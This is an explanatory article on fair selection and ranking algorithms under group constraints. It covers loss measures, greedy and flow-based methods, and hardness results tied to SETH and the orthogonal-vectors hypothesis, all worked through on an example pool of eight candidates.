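# Fair top-k selection, fair ranking and fair selection under group constraints

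## What are the four problems, and how do they differ?

Fair selection and fair ranking are computer science problems in which an institution chooses or orders people by a measured score while giving each of several groups an adequate share of the places. They arise when there are more candidates than places, or more people than an institution can serve at once, as in hiring, university admission, lending, recruiters' search engines and hospital waiting lists. Earlier research on fair algorithms dealt mainly with classification, where a program puts each person into a class such as "gets the loan" or "does not". In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) stress that a classifier can judge each person separately, whereas in a ranking nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down.

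### One pool of candidates

Suppose a company has eight applicants for a job and time to interview four. It has given each applicant a score, a single number that summarizes their measured quality. Four applicants (P1 to P4) belong to a protected group, meaning a group whose representation the company is legally required to ensure or has chosen to ensure. The other four (N1 to N4) do not.

| Place by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
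|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
| Score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The table shows the colour-blind ranking, which orders candidates by score alone, ignoring group membership. If the company interviews the top four, it interviews no protected candidates, even though P1 scores only two points below N4.

The scores themselves may be unfair. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), the paper from which the four problems below come, gives the example of an airline that judges pilots by hours flown. If black pilots get fewer chances to fly, they log fewer hours, and their scores reflect that past disadvantage. The mathematics can start from a score without settling whether it is just. The algorithm also doesn't determine which group to protect or what share that group should have. The paper cites two examples of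 such targets, a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in US federal agencies and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts.

A group constraint turns such a target into a limit on how many members of a group the institution chooses, or on how much attention the group receives. The limit can be a minimum or a maximum, and Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) use both in *Fairness in Aggregation*. For each group, they fix two fractions, α and β, and require the first k places to include at least αk of the group's members (rounded down) and at most βk (rounded up). With k = 4 and α = 0.5 for the protected group, the company must interview at least two of P1 to P4.

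*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) describes two well-known rules that have a different form. The Rooney rule, which began with the hiring of American football coaches, requires an interview for at least one candidate from the underrepresented group. The four-fifths rule, part of US guidelines on employee selection, requires that group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. In the pool above, the Rooney rule requires interviewing at least one protected candidate. The four-fifths rule requires at least two, because interviewing one of the four protected candidates and three of the four unprotected candidates gives a ratio of only a third.

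Constraints also differ in where on the list they apply. A prefix is the first i places of a ranking, for some i. A prefix constraint is a group constraint that must hold in every prefix, not only in the final set. The 2022 survey illustrates this with eight college applicants, four women and four men, of whom the top four get interviews. By score, three of the top four are men. Replacing the fourth applicant with the fifth gives two women and two men. But the interviews follow the ranking, and both men still come before either woman, so balancing every prefix also requires reordering these four people.

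Most of this work also requires in-group order, which Zehlike and colleagues call in-group monotonicity. Under this rule, the institution chooses and ranks members of the same group by decreasing score. The company may pass over N3 for P2, but never N2 for N3. Of the 70 ways to pick four people out of eight, only five respect in-group order. There is one for each possible number of protected candidates from zero to four, so that number determines who is interviewed.

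### Three measures of lost quality

Suppose the company wants two protected candidates among its four, and so invites N1, N2, P1 and P2, listed in that order. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much quality it has given up. Let q(i) be the score of candidate i.

- Total loss = (the sum of q(i) over the k highest scorers in the pool) − (the sum of q(i) over the k people chosen).
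- Selection loss = the largest value of q(i) − q(j) where i is left out and j is chosen, or 0 if no such difference is positive.
- Ordering loss = the largest value of q(i) − q(j) where both are on the list and j stands above i, or 0 if no such difference is positive.

The best unconstrained set, N1 to N4, has a summed score of 350. The chosen set has 95 + 90 + 78 + 70 = 333, so the total loss is 17. The selection loss is 15, the difference between the strongest person left out (N3, with 85) and the weakest person chosen (P2, with 70). The ordering loss is 0 because the four people are listed in score order. If the company listed them as N1, P1, N2, P2, the total loss and the selection loss would not change, but the ordering loss would be 12 because N2 would be below P1, who scored 12 points less.

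Total loss is the simplest measure in the 2022 survey. The other two measures come from the 2017 paper, which gives them the opposite sign and calls them selection utility and ordering utility. A selection loss of 15 is therefore a selection utility of −15, and the highest possible value of either utility is zero.

Total loss concerns the employer, who wants a strong group of interviewees and cares little who is in it. A total loss of 17 could come from one applicant losing a place to someone 17 points weaker, or from seventeen applicants each losing a place to someone one point weaker. Selection loss and ordering loss concern the person with the largest grievance, here N3. Zehlike and colleagues chose worst cases over averages so that they could trace each loss to an individual, in keeping with the idea that people with equal qualifications should get equal treatment. As a result, smaller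 grievances are not counted. N4 also loses an interview to P2, with a gap of 10 points, but the selection loss would still be 15 if N4 had never applied.

### The four problems

Zehlike and colleagues distinguish the problems by whether the order matters, whether the whole pool must be ordered, and whether k is fixed in advance.

#### Fair top-k selection

The company decides only who gets an interview, so it picks one of the 70 possible sets of four. Quality can be measured by selection loss, which the 2017 paper uses here, or by total loss. A set has no order, so ordering loss and prefix constraints don't apply. The group constraint applies once, to the whole set.

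Interview shortlists are often of this kind. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, notes that employers frequently ignore the relative ranking of the people they invite, because the hiring decision rests mainly on the interview. Company boards are another case, since directors are not ranked. Melis, in *Women on boards directive to be implemented by 30 June*, summarises the European rule for large listed companies: by 30 June 2026 the less represented sex had to hold at least 40% of non-executive directorships, or at least 33% of all directorships. Boards fit the mathematical problem less closely on quality. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022) refers to an objective comparison of candidates' suitability, competence and professional performance, and a company would have to reduce these to one number before it could compute any of the losses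 above.

#### Fair ranking

In this problem, everyone in the pool gets a place, and the institution decides only the order. Eight candidates can be ordered in 40,320 ways, or 70 if the order within each group is fixed. Because nobody is left out, the selection loss and the total loss are always zero, and only the ordering loss matters. A group constraint on the final set has no effect either, because the full list always contains four protected candidates out of eight. Only a constraint on prefixes of the list, or on the attention that different places attract, can change the ranking.

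Suppose two of the first four places must go to protected candidates. The ranking that otherwise stays as close to score order as possible is N1, N2, P1, P2, N3, N4, P3, P4. N3 now ranks below P2, and the ordering loss is 15. The selection loss in the interview problem is also 15 and comes from the same pair, because the 2017 paper treats everyone left out of a list of k as if they all stood at place k + 1. A selection loss is therefore an ordering loss across the cut-off. The two problems differ in what happens to N3, who gets no interview in the interview problem but is fifth in line in this one.

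*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) instead measures the disturbance by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of candidates whose relative order has changed. In the list above, P1 and P2 have each overtaken N3 and N4, so the distance is four. Each pair counts equally, whether the candidates' scores differ by two points or fifteen.

A full ranking includes every candidate, so its lower places deserve as much attention as its top. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA*IR*, argue that fairness research often overlooks the bottom of rankings. Once a method has placed all the members of one group, every remaining place goes to the other group. This seems harmless when only the top matters, but much less so when being ranked last is itself a disadvantage.

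Waiting lists are the clearest real example, and Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) describes one. Hospitals in parts of the country ordered patients waiting for surgery by a score. In the northern region, the score combined clinical specialty, clinical priority, days already waited, ethnic group, the deprivation of the patient's area and residence in metropolitan Auckland. Every patient stayed on the list; the score affected how soon the hospital got in touch to book a date, and staff could override it. The hospitals put group membership into the score itself rather than setting a minimum for each prefix, which is a different remedy for the same kind of decision. The review panel could not determine whether the tools had reduced inequities, because the hospitals had introduced them alongside several other measures.

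#### Fair top-k ranking

The institution picks k people and puts them in order. With k = 4 there are 1,680 possible lists, or 16 with in-group order, since each of the four places then goes to either the next N or the next P. Selection loss and ordering loss both apply and can conflict, so a full statement of the problem has to say which takes priority. Zehlike and colleagues put selection loss first. They consider the lists that respect in-group order and contain enough protected candidates in every prefix, with the minimum set by a statistical test. Among these they look for the smallest selection loss, and among the lists that achieve it, the smallest ordering loss. Their algorithm, also called FA*IR, solves the problem in this form.

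This decision arises with every query on a recruiters' search engine. The 2017 paper gives results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for economists, women were 27% of the first forty profiles but only 10% of the first ten. In a search for market research analysts, men were 43% of the first forty but only 20% of the first ten. A recruiter who stops after one screen therefore sees a different gender mix from one who scrolls on, and a group constraint on the forty profiles as a set would not prevent this.

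#### Fair selection

In the last problem, k is not fixed. The institution decides how many people to accept as well as which ones. Eight candidates allow 256 possible selections, from nobody to everybody, or 25 if candidates within each group must be accepted in order. Lending is the usual example. The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) lists getting a loan among the favourable outcomes that a classifier can assign. A bank with enough capital can approve P1 without refusing N4.

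This changes what the losses mean. Total loss compares the chosen set with the best set of the same size, but when the size is part of the decision, there is no obvious set to compare with. Selection loss still has a meaning, but it is zero if the institution accepts all eight candidates, and also if it accepts the top six, who include two protected candidates. Neither measure alone gives the institution a reason to stop accepting candidates. Zehlike and colleagues say that the problem resembles classification and suggest maximising some combination of group fairness, selection utility and ordering utility. They leave open how to combine the three, which would have to be defined first. In their framing, ordering loss can still apply here. It has no meaning for a bank that only approves or rejects loans, but it becomes relevant if the bank also processes the approved loans in order of priority.

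In all four problems, the goal is to keep quality as high as possible while meeting a fairness requirement. Zehlike and colleagues also mention a variant that only requires the loss to stay within a bound ε, the loss budget. The company may invite N1, N2, P1 and P2 if the budget is 15 points of selection loss, but not if it is 10.

The problems also differ in how hard they are to solve. Chakraborty and colleagues study how to combine several judges' rankings into one fair list that is as close as possible to all of them, measuring distance by how many places each candidate shifts. If the institution needs only the top k in order, their algorithm finds the best fair list in polynomial time. If it needs the whole pool in order, with the same constraint on the first k places, they can guarantee only a list whose total distance from the judges' rankings is at most twice the minimum. Without the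 fairness constraint, an optimal ranking of the whole pool can be found efficiently.

### The same names for different problems

The four names come from the 2017 paper, but other authors do not keep to them. The most confusing name is "fair top-k selection". Here it means picking the k best candidates under group constraints. In Cai's 2025 paper it means finding a fair scoring formula, a set of weights for, say, school grades and test scores, such that the k highest scorers satisfy the group constraint. The institution chooses the formula and accepts the k highest scorers, rather than picking people directly. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) extends that problem to several protected groups under the same name, but its review of earlier work also uses the name in the sense used here.

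The term "fair selection" is just as ambiguous. Emelianov and colleagues use it for decisions with a fixed selection budget, meaning a set fraction of the candidates, and they distinguish selection from classification by that budget. In the 2017 paper's terms, this is fair top-k selection. The 2022 survey calls the same problem set selection and treats it as a ranking whose order is ignored. Ando and Yokoi use "fair ranking" for problems whose output orders the whole pool, even if the constraint applies only to the first k places. Chakraborty and colleagues use it for any list, complete or partial, that meets the limits in its first k places.

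The definition of "utility loss" also varies. In the 2017 paper, it is a gap between two individuals. In Cai's 2026 paper, it is the total loss divided by the summed score of the best unconstrained set. For N1, N2, P1 and P2, the selection loss is 15 points under the 2017 definition, and the loss is 17/350, or just under 5%, under Cai's.

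## How is the best set of k chosen when groups must be represented?

Fair top-k selection is easy when every candidate belongs to exactly one group, because the institution can sort each group by score and pick from the top of each list. It becomes harder when candidates can belong to several groups, and with enough overlapping groups it can be hard even to tell whether any set of k candidates meets all the limits.

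### Two groups that do not overlap

Ranked from highest to lowest, the unprotected candidates' scores are n(1), n(2), and so on, and the protected candidates' scores are p(1), p(2), and so on. In the company's pool, n(3) is 85 and p(2) is 70. If the company wants exactly m protected candidates among its k interviewees, its best choice is the top m protected candidates and the top k − m unprotected candidates.

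An exchange argument proves this. Suppose a set with m protected members includes one person but leaves out a higher-scoring member of the same group, such as a set that includes P3 but not P2. Swapping the two keeps the group counts the same, so the set still meets the constraint, and raises the summed score, in this case by 10. Repeating such swaps until none are left always produces the set with the top scorers from each group. Since no swap lowers the summed score, no other set with m protected members can have a higher one.

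These swaps cannot increase the selection loss either. P2 replaces the weaker P3, so everyone still left out is compared with P2 instead of P3, which widens no gap. P3 is now left out instead of P2, and because P3 is weaker, this widens no gap either. The same set is therefore best by both total loss and selection loss.

What does one more reserved place cost? To go from m protected candidates to m + 1, the company drops its weakest unprotected interviewee, who scores n(k − m), and invites the best protected candidate still outside, who scores p(m + 1). The cost is

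n(k − m) − p(m + 1).

As m grows, the person dropped comes from higher up the unprotected list and the person invited comes from further down the protected list. The gap between their scores is the total score lost by giving the protected group another place, so this loss never shrinks as m grows.

| Protected members (m) | Best set | Summed score | Cost of the last reserved place | Total loss | Selection loss |
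|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N1, N2, N3, N4 | 350 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | N1, N2, N3, P1 | 348 | 80 − 78 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | N1, N2, P1, P2 | 333 | 85 − 70 = 15 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 | N1, P1, P2, P3 | 303 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 47 | 30 |
| 4 | P1, P2, P3, P4 | 258 | 95 − 50 = 45 | 92 | 45 |

The total loss is the sum of the losses from each place in the quota. Because each additional place adds a larger loss than the one before, doubling the quota from two places to four multiplies the total loss by more than five.

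In every row with a reserved place, the selection loss equals the loss from the last reserved place. This holds whenever the quota binds, meaning that it requires more protected candidates than the colour-blind top k contains. The strongest person left out is then the one who lost a place in the last exchange, and the weakest person selected is the one who gained it. With three reserved places, these are N2 (90) and P3 (60), so the selection loss is 30. The total loss is therefore at least the selection loss and at most the selection loss times the number of exchanges. In this example, the total loss is 47, which lies between 30 and 90.

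A quota that the top k candidates already meet doesn't lower the total score. In an example from the 2022 survey by Zehlike and colleagues, four men apply to college with scores of 14, 12, 10 and 6, and four women with scores of 11, 8, 7 and 4. For the first woman's place, the formula gives a loss of 6 − 11 = −5, which is negative because she is among the top four on her score alone. The second place loses 10 − 8 = 2 points, the third 5 and the fourth 10. A university that must interview at least m women therefore starts with the top four by score. If that set has too few women, it repeatedly makes the swap that loses the fewest points until it has enough.

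### Several groups that do not overlap

The method extends to any number of groups, each with a lower and an upper limit, as long as each person belongs to only one group. The institution first selects the top members of each group until it meets that group's lower limit. It then fills the remaining places with the highest scorers left, skipping any group that has reached its upper limit. This works if the lower limits add up to no more than k and the groups can supply k people without exceeding their upper limits.

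Suppose the protected applicants P1 and P2 are in group B, and P3 and P4 are in group A. The company must interview at least one person from group A and at most two unprotected applicants. It reserves a place for P3, then adds N1 and N2. Because of the cap on unprotected applicants, it skips N3 and N4 and gives the last place to P1. The selected applicants' scores sum to 323, a loss of 27 points. The minimum for group A causes 20 points of that loss, since P3 (60) replaces N4 (80), and the cap causes the other 7, since P1 (78) replaces N3 (85).

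Another exchange shows that no permitted set does better. Suppose a rival set also respects in-group order. Both sets have k members, so if they differ, the rival has fewer people from some group X and more from some group Y. The procedure gave X an unreserved place while Y still had room and someone available, so that member of X must have scored at least as high as Y's next candidate. The rival can swap its weakest member of Y for the next candidate from X without lowering its summed score or breaking a limit. Repeating such swaps turns the rival into the procedure's set. As before, each swap brings in someone at least as strong as the person who leaves, so the selection loss can't rise either.

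Selection loss distinguishes less well between better and worse choices here than with two groups. In the example it is 25, the gap between N3 and P3. It would still be 25 if the company invited P2 instead of P1, although the total loss would grow from 27 to 35. Only in-group order rules out that worse choice.

### People who belong to several groups

A Black woman counts towards both a minimum for women and a minimum for Black applicants. When groups overlap like this, reserving places one group at a time no longer guarantees the best set.

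Suppose group A now consists of P2 and P4, and group B of P3 and P4. The company must interview at least one member of each group. If it reserves a place for the best member of each, it takes P2 and P3 and adds N1 and N2, for a total score of 315. But P4 belongs to both groups, so N1, N2, N3 and P4 also meet both limits, with a total score of 320.

| Set | Total loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
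| N1, N2, N3, P4 | 30 | 30 |
| N1, N2, P2, P3 | 35 | 25 |

The two measures now lead to different choices. The company gives up less quality overall if it invites one weak applicant who counts toward two groups, but the largest individual grievance is smaller if it invites two stronger applicants who count toward one group each. The company has to decide which measure matters more, a choice that never arises with disjoint groups.

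The best set also may not follow score order within a group. The set with the smallest total loss includes P4 and leaves out P2, even though both are in group A and P2 scored 20 points more. Score order still applies among people who belong to exactly the same groups. Swapping one for another doesn't affect whether the limits are met, so the higher scorer should be chosen first.

Meeting the limits for A and B separately also doesn't ensure that anyone who belongs to both gets an interview, as the set with P2 and P3 shows. Cai handles this by treating an intersection such as "Black Female" as a further group with its own limits.

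The problem can still be solved efficiently when groups overlap. If the limits concern two attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, and each person has one value of each, every applicant can be drawn as a link between a sex and an ethnicity. A standard network-flow algorithm then efficiently finds the set with the smallest total loss. With three attributes, each with many possible values, the problem includes three-dimensional matching, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

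### Ties and the Set Cover problem

Cai's own hardness proof starts from ties. In his problem, the institution fixes a scoring formula and accepts the k highest scorers, but ties can leave more than one possible top-k set. If P1 had scored 80 instead of 78, the company would have two top-four sets, one with N4 and one with P1, and only the set with P1 would contain a protected candidate. Cai calls a formula fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets all the limits. Checking a formula therefore means searching among the tied candidates for a combination that meets them.

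The proof turns Set Cover, an NP-hard problem, into this search. In Set Cover, the task is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element in a given list.

1. For each element, create a protected group.
2. For each set, create a candidate who belongs to the groups of all the elements in that set.
3. Give every candidate the same score.
4. Require at least one member of every group among the k chosen, with an upper limit of k, so that the upper limit never matters.

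Suppose there are four elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4}. This gives four tied candidates and four groups. No single candidate belongs to all four groups, so the limits can't hold for k = 1. They can hold for k = 2, with the candidates for {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the smallest cover has two sets. In general, a program that could quickly check whether the limits can hold could find the size of the smallest cover by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until they can. The program doesn't need to output the candidates it found, because determining that size is already NP-hard.

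All the candidates have equal scores, so every possible choice has a total loss of zero and the only difficulty is meeting the limits. When an institution picks people directly, the proof doesn't depend on the scores, because whether some set of k people meets the limits depends only on who belongs to which group.

The construction requires the number of groups to grow with the number of candidates, but a university that tracks sex and four ethnic categories has the same few groups however many people apply.

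### Few groups and few places

Cai has an algorithm that is fast when there are few groups. It first selects everyone who scores above the cut-off, then fills the remaining places from the people tied at the cut-off. Tied people who belong to the same groups are interchangeable, so the algorithm sorts them by their combination of memberships, which Cai calls a profile. With g groups, there are at most 2^g profiles. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the remaining places among the profiles, rather than every combination of tied people, and checks the group counts for each division.

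Suppose 1,000 candidates tie for four places. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them. But with two groups, each candidate has one of four profiles: in neither group, only the first, only the second, or both. There are just 35 ways to divide the four places among these profiles. For a fixed number of groups and a small k, the running time of a search over these divisions grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

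The same idea works when scores differ and the institution picks people directly. For each way of dividing the k places among the profiles, the institution takes the highest scorers within each profile. It then keeps the best permitted set, judged by whichever loss it prefers. In the example with P4 in both groups, P2, P3 and P4 each have a profile to themselves, and everyone else belongs to neither group. The company need only consider eight sets, one for each way of including or excluding those three, and five of them meet the limits.

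The advantage of combining candidates with the same profile disappears as the number of groups grows. With ten groups, there are 1,024 possible profiles, so every candidate in a pool of 1,000 could have a different one.

### How much faster than exhaustive search?

Trying every set of k among n candidates takes about n^k steps. Cai proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case when the number of groups grows like the logarithm of n, if the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis, a conjecture, is true. For 1,000 candidates, the base-2 logarithm is about 10.

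The orthogonal-vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s each, whether some string from one list and some string from the other have no position where both contain a 1. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. Under the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis, for every δ > 0 there is a constant α such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−δ) steps when the strings have length α log n.

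Cai turns each string into a candidate and each position into a group, and a candidate belongs to the groups where its string has a 1. All candidates have the same score, k is 2, and at most one chosen candidate may belong to each of these groups. Two extra groups mark which list a candidate came from, and each must have at least one chosen member. For instance, if 101 is in one list and 010 is in the other, the first becomes a candidate in groups 1 and 3 and the second a candidate in group 2. They share no group, so this pair is permitted. A permitted pair exists exactly when the lists contain an orthogonal pair, so a much faster fairness check would refute the hypothesis.

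For larger k, the construction uses k lists and allows at most k − 1 chosen items from each position's group, so every permitted set has at least one 0 in every position. The hypothesis for k lists gives a lower bound close to n^k.

### The lower bound after October 2026

The main reason to believe the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis used to be the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns formulas made of clauses, each containing a few alternatives, at least one of which must be true. According to SETH, as the number of alternatives allowed per clause grows, no algorithm can tell whether such a formula has a solution much faster than by trying all 2^N settings of its N variables.

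Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out the standard link between SETH and finding orthogonal pairs of strings. The reduction splits a formula's N variables into halves and lists all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a string with one position per clause, which is 0 if the setting makes that clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two strings, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when every clause is true under at least one of the two settings, so that together they solve the formula. With n = 2^(N/2), an algorithm that found orthogonal pairs in n^(2−δ) steps would solve the formula in about 2^((1−δ/2)N) steps, which SETH rules out.

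SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves these formulas for any fixed clause length in about 2 to the power N log log N/√(log N), which eventually falls below 2^(cN) for every constant c > 0. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion for clauses with three alternatives. The failure of these hypotheses does not make their consequences false, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

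The NP-hardness result is unaffected. The translation from Set Cover never used SETH, and the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

The orthogonal-vectors hypothesis also remains unrefuted, though it has less support. A fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for formulas, but the reverse doesn't follow. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, November 2026) describes the conjecture as open even for two lists. The best known algorithm for strings of length c log n takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps. It beats n² for any given c, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as c grows, which the hypothesis allows. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) discusses some earlier lower bounds, on a problem unrelated to fairness, that were first stated under SETH but proved through orthogonal vectors. These bounds therefore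 hold directly under the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis, and the refutation of SETH doesn't affect them. The same is true of Cai's bound.

Chukhin also proves part of the conjecture without assuming anything. The proof covers circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, a simple model of computation that can express exhaustive search. Such circuits need at least n^(k−ε) gates to solve the problem for k lists, for any fixed ε > 0, once the strings are as long as a suitable power of log n. Cai's translation only copies the bits of each string into a candidate's memberships, so the same bound applies to circuits that check fairness with that many groups. The question remains open for ordinary programs, which are not limited to a fixed number of layers.

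It is harder to judge how much confidence the hypothesis deserves. People have tried and failed for decades to find a fast algorithm, but that is weaker evidence than it was before October 2026, because other conjectures with similar records have since been refuted. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, which underlies one of the lower bounds Cai quotes for the search for fair weights. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed another argument for the hardness of orthogonal vectors, although that argument applied to longer strings than Cai uses.

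String length is also the obstacle to replacing SETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a similar hypothesis for formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open. When clauses have a fixed length, researchers can reduce a formula to simpler ones with few clauses, which gives short strings, but no suitable method is known for clauses of unlimited length. Zhou shows that a newer conjecture about a special family of formulas would make orthogonal vectors hard for strings of length about (log n)^(2+ε), but not for strings of length proportional to log n. Combined with Cai's translation for k = 2, this would rule out a fast deterministic fairness check only when there are many more groups. For 1,000 candidates, log n is about 10 and its square is about 100.

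## What changes when the order matters?

After choosing N1, N2, P1 and P2, the company can still put both protected candidates at the bottom of the list. The orders N1, N2, P1, P2 and N1, P1, N2, P2 contain the same people, but only the second has a protected candidate in the first two places. If a recruiter phones only the first two people on the list, the first order leaves out both protected candidates.

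To compare orders, researchers usually weight each place in the list by the attention it is likely to get. The most common weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a quality measure for search engines, and give place i the weight 1/log₂(i + 1). The first four weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. The list's discounted score is the sum of each score multiplied by the weight of its place.

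| List | Protected candidates in the first two places | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| N1, N2, N3, N4 | 0 | 228.7 |
| N1, N2, P1, P2 | 0 | 220.9 |
| N1, P1, N2, P2 | 1 | 219.4 |

Replacing N3 and N4 with P1 and P2 costs 7.8 points. Moving P1 above N2 costs another 1.6.

### A value for every person in every place

*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) treats which candidates to select and how to order them as a single problem. In its model, W(i, j) is the value of putting candidate i in place j. For every group and every prefix, the institution may set lower and upper limits on the number of group members in that prefix. The goal is to maximize the total value while meeting all the limits. The discounted score is the special case W(i, j) = q(i) × v(j), where v(j) is the weight of place j.

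Most of their results depend on two conditions on these values. Let candidate a be stronger than candidate b, and let place s be above place t.

- Monotone: W(a, s) ≥ W(b, s) and W(a, s) ≥ W(a, t). A stronger candidate is worth at least as much in any given place, and any given candidate is worth at least as much higher up.
- Monge: W(a, s) + W(b, t) ≥ W(a, t) + W(b, s). Putting the stronger of two people in the higher of two places never lowers the sum.

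Discounted scores always satisfy the Monge condition, because the two sides differ by (q(a) − q(b)) × (v(s) − v(t)), and neither factor is negative. For N2 and P1 in second and third place, the difference is 12 × 0.131, or about 1.6 points, as in the table.

The limits apply to prefixes, counted from the top, because limits on separate stretches of the list can have no effect. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) explains the problem for rankings with ties. A 50% target for a stretch of one place rounds to a minimum of zero and a maximum of one, so a candidate from either group may fill it. If each place is treated as a separate stretch, the colour-blind ranking passes even with no protected candidate in the top half. The same target requires two protected candidates in a prefix of four.

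A single sum of weighted scores combines selection and ordering. Leaving a candidate out is the same as giving them a place with weight zero, so the sum counts losing an interview and slipping down the list as the same kind of loss. The weights determine how much each loss counts, and they can change who is selected. Suppose a company has two places and needs at least one member of group A and one of group B. Its candidates score 80 (in neither group), 70 (in A), 62 (in B) and 50 (in both). Without weights, the best pair is 70 and 62, with a sum of 132 against 130 for 80 and 50. With the DCG weights, the best pair is 80 and 50, with 111.5 against 109.1, because the first place counts for more. Zehlike and colleagues' FA\*IR avoids this trade-off by putting selection loss ahead of ordering loss.

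### Filling the list from the top

When each candidate belongs to one group and there are only upper limits, a greedy method finds the best list. It fills the places from the top, each time taking the strongest remaining candidate whose group is still below its limit.

Suppose the company wants at least one protected candidate in the first two places and at least two in the first four. With only two groups, a minimum for one group sets a maximum for the other, so at most one unprotected candidate can be in the first two places and at most two in the first four. The method puts N1 first. It can't put N2 second, so it takes P1. N2 comes third. N3 would then exceed the maximum, so P2 comes fourth, giving the ranking N1, P1, N2, P2.

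Celis and colleagues use an exchange argument, like the one for sets, to prove that this works. Suppose a best list differs from the greedy list, and at the highest place where they differ, the greedy list has candidate A and the other list has candidate O. The caps allowed either candidate there, and the greedy method took the stronger, so A scores at least as high as O. If A appears lower in the other list, we can swap A and O in that list.

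1. By the Monge condition, the swap can't lower the total.
2. O's group now has fewer members in the prefixes between the two places, which no cap forbids.
3. A's group has one more member in those prefixes. But in-group order means that nobody else from A's group stands between the two places, so the count is the one the greedy method had already found permissible.

If A isn't on the other list, A can replace O. Repeating these steps turns the other list into the greedy one without losing value. This argument holds if a group's cap never falls as the prefix gets longer. An institution can ensure this beforehand by lowering earlier caps to match later ones, since a cap of one for the first three places already rules out two group members in the first two.

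The running time grows with the number of candidates plus the product of the number of places and the number of groups, so the method is practical even for very long lists.

### Minimums as well as maximums

With three or more groups, a minimum for one group no longer implies a maximum for another. The second step of the proof then fails, because moving O down the list could take O's group below its minimum.

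For this case, Celis and colleagues use a flow network in which each person on the list is one unit of flow. Each group has a staircase with one step per place, with the last place at the bottom. A person enters at the bottom, climbs to the step for their place and leaves there. Each place has room for one person. Every group member in the first two places has to climb from step three to step two, so capping their number means limiting how many people make that climb.

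Each climb adds the value the person gains by moving up. P1 is worth 33.6 points in fourth place, 5.4 more in third and 10.2 more in second, for a total of 49.2, P1's discounted score in second place. To enforce a minimum of one, the method adds a very large bonus for the first member who makes the climb. By the Monge condition, the strongest members gain most from each climb, so the best flow automatically places them highest.

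A standard minimum-cost-flow algorithm, which treats the earnings as negative costs, then finds the best list. It takes about n²m log m steps for n places and m candidates, which is slower than the greedy method. Celis and colleagues left open whether a nearly linear-time method exists for both kinds of limit.

### People with several attributes

If candidates can belong to several groups, it helps to sort them by their combination of memberships, as in Cai's method for sets. People with the same combination should appear in score order, so a partial list can be described by how many people it includes from each combination. Celis and colleagues use these counts to build the best list one place at a time. With ten places and four combinations, there are 1,001 possible sets of counts, compared with more than a million ways to assign combinations to places. For n places and q combinations,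 the number of sets of counts grows roughly as n^q, so the method is practical only when q is small.

When candidates can have three or more attributes, even deciding whether a permitted list exists is NP-hard. The proof uses hypergraph matching, a known hard problem in which the task is to find n disjoint sets in a collection of sets with at most three elements each. It turns each element into an attribute and each set into a candidate with those attributes, then allows at most one person with each attribute. A permitted list of n people is then exactly a choice of n disjoint sets. The difficulty comes from selecting the people rather than ordering them, because a cap of one on the whole list already implies a cap of one on every prefix.

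With two attributes per person, the selection problem can still be solved efficiently, but Celis and colleagues left open whether this holds with limits on every prefix. They also show that the problem remains hard even if lists may exceed the caps by a constant factor, when people can have any number of attributes. For any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances with a permitted list from instances where every list exceeds some cap by more than a factor of c.

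They do have a fast approximation for upper limits if, for every place on a list of n, there are at least n people whose attributes all have caps that rise at that place. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a candidate and a place, from the most valuable down, and accepts each pair that breaks no cap. This can leave gaps, which a second pass fills by applying the same caps but counting from zero. The list is worth at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best permitted value, where Δ is the largest number of attributes a person has, because accepting one pair can block at most Δ + 2 others: one for the same place, one for the same person and one for each attribute.

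The guarantee is weak for a shortlist. With three attributes, it ensures only a fifth of the best value, but even the worst possible list from the company's pool, with the four weakest candidates in reverse order, has more than two thirds of the colour-blind discounted score. The two passes can also select twice as many people from a group as its cap allows, so a group capped at five of ten places could fill all ten. Celis and colleagues expect smaller violations in practice because the worst cases require high scorers with many attributes.

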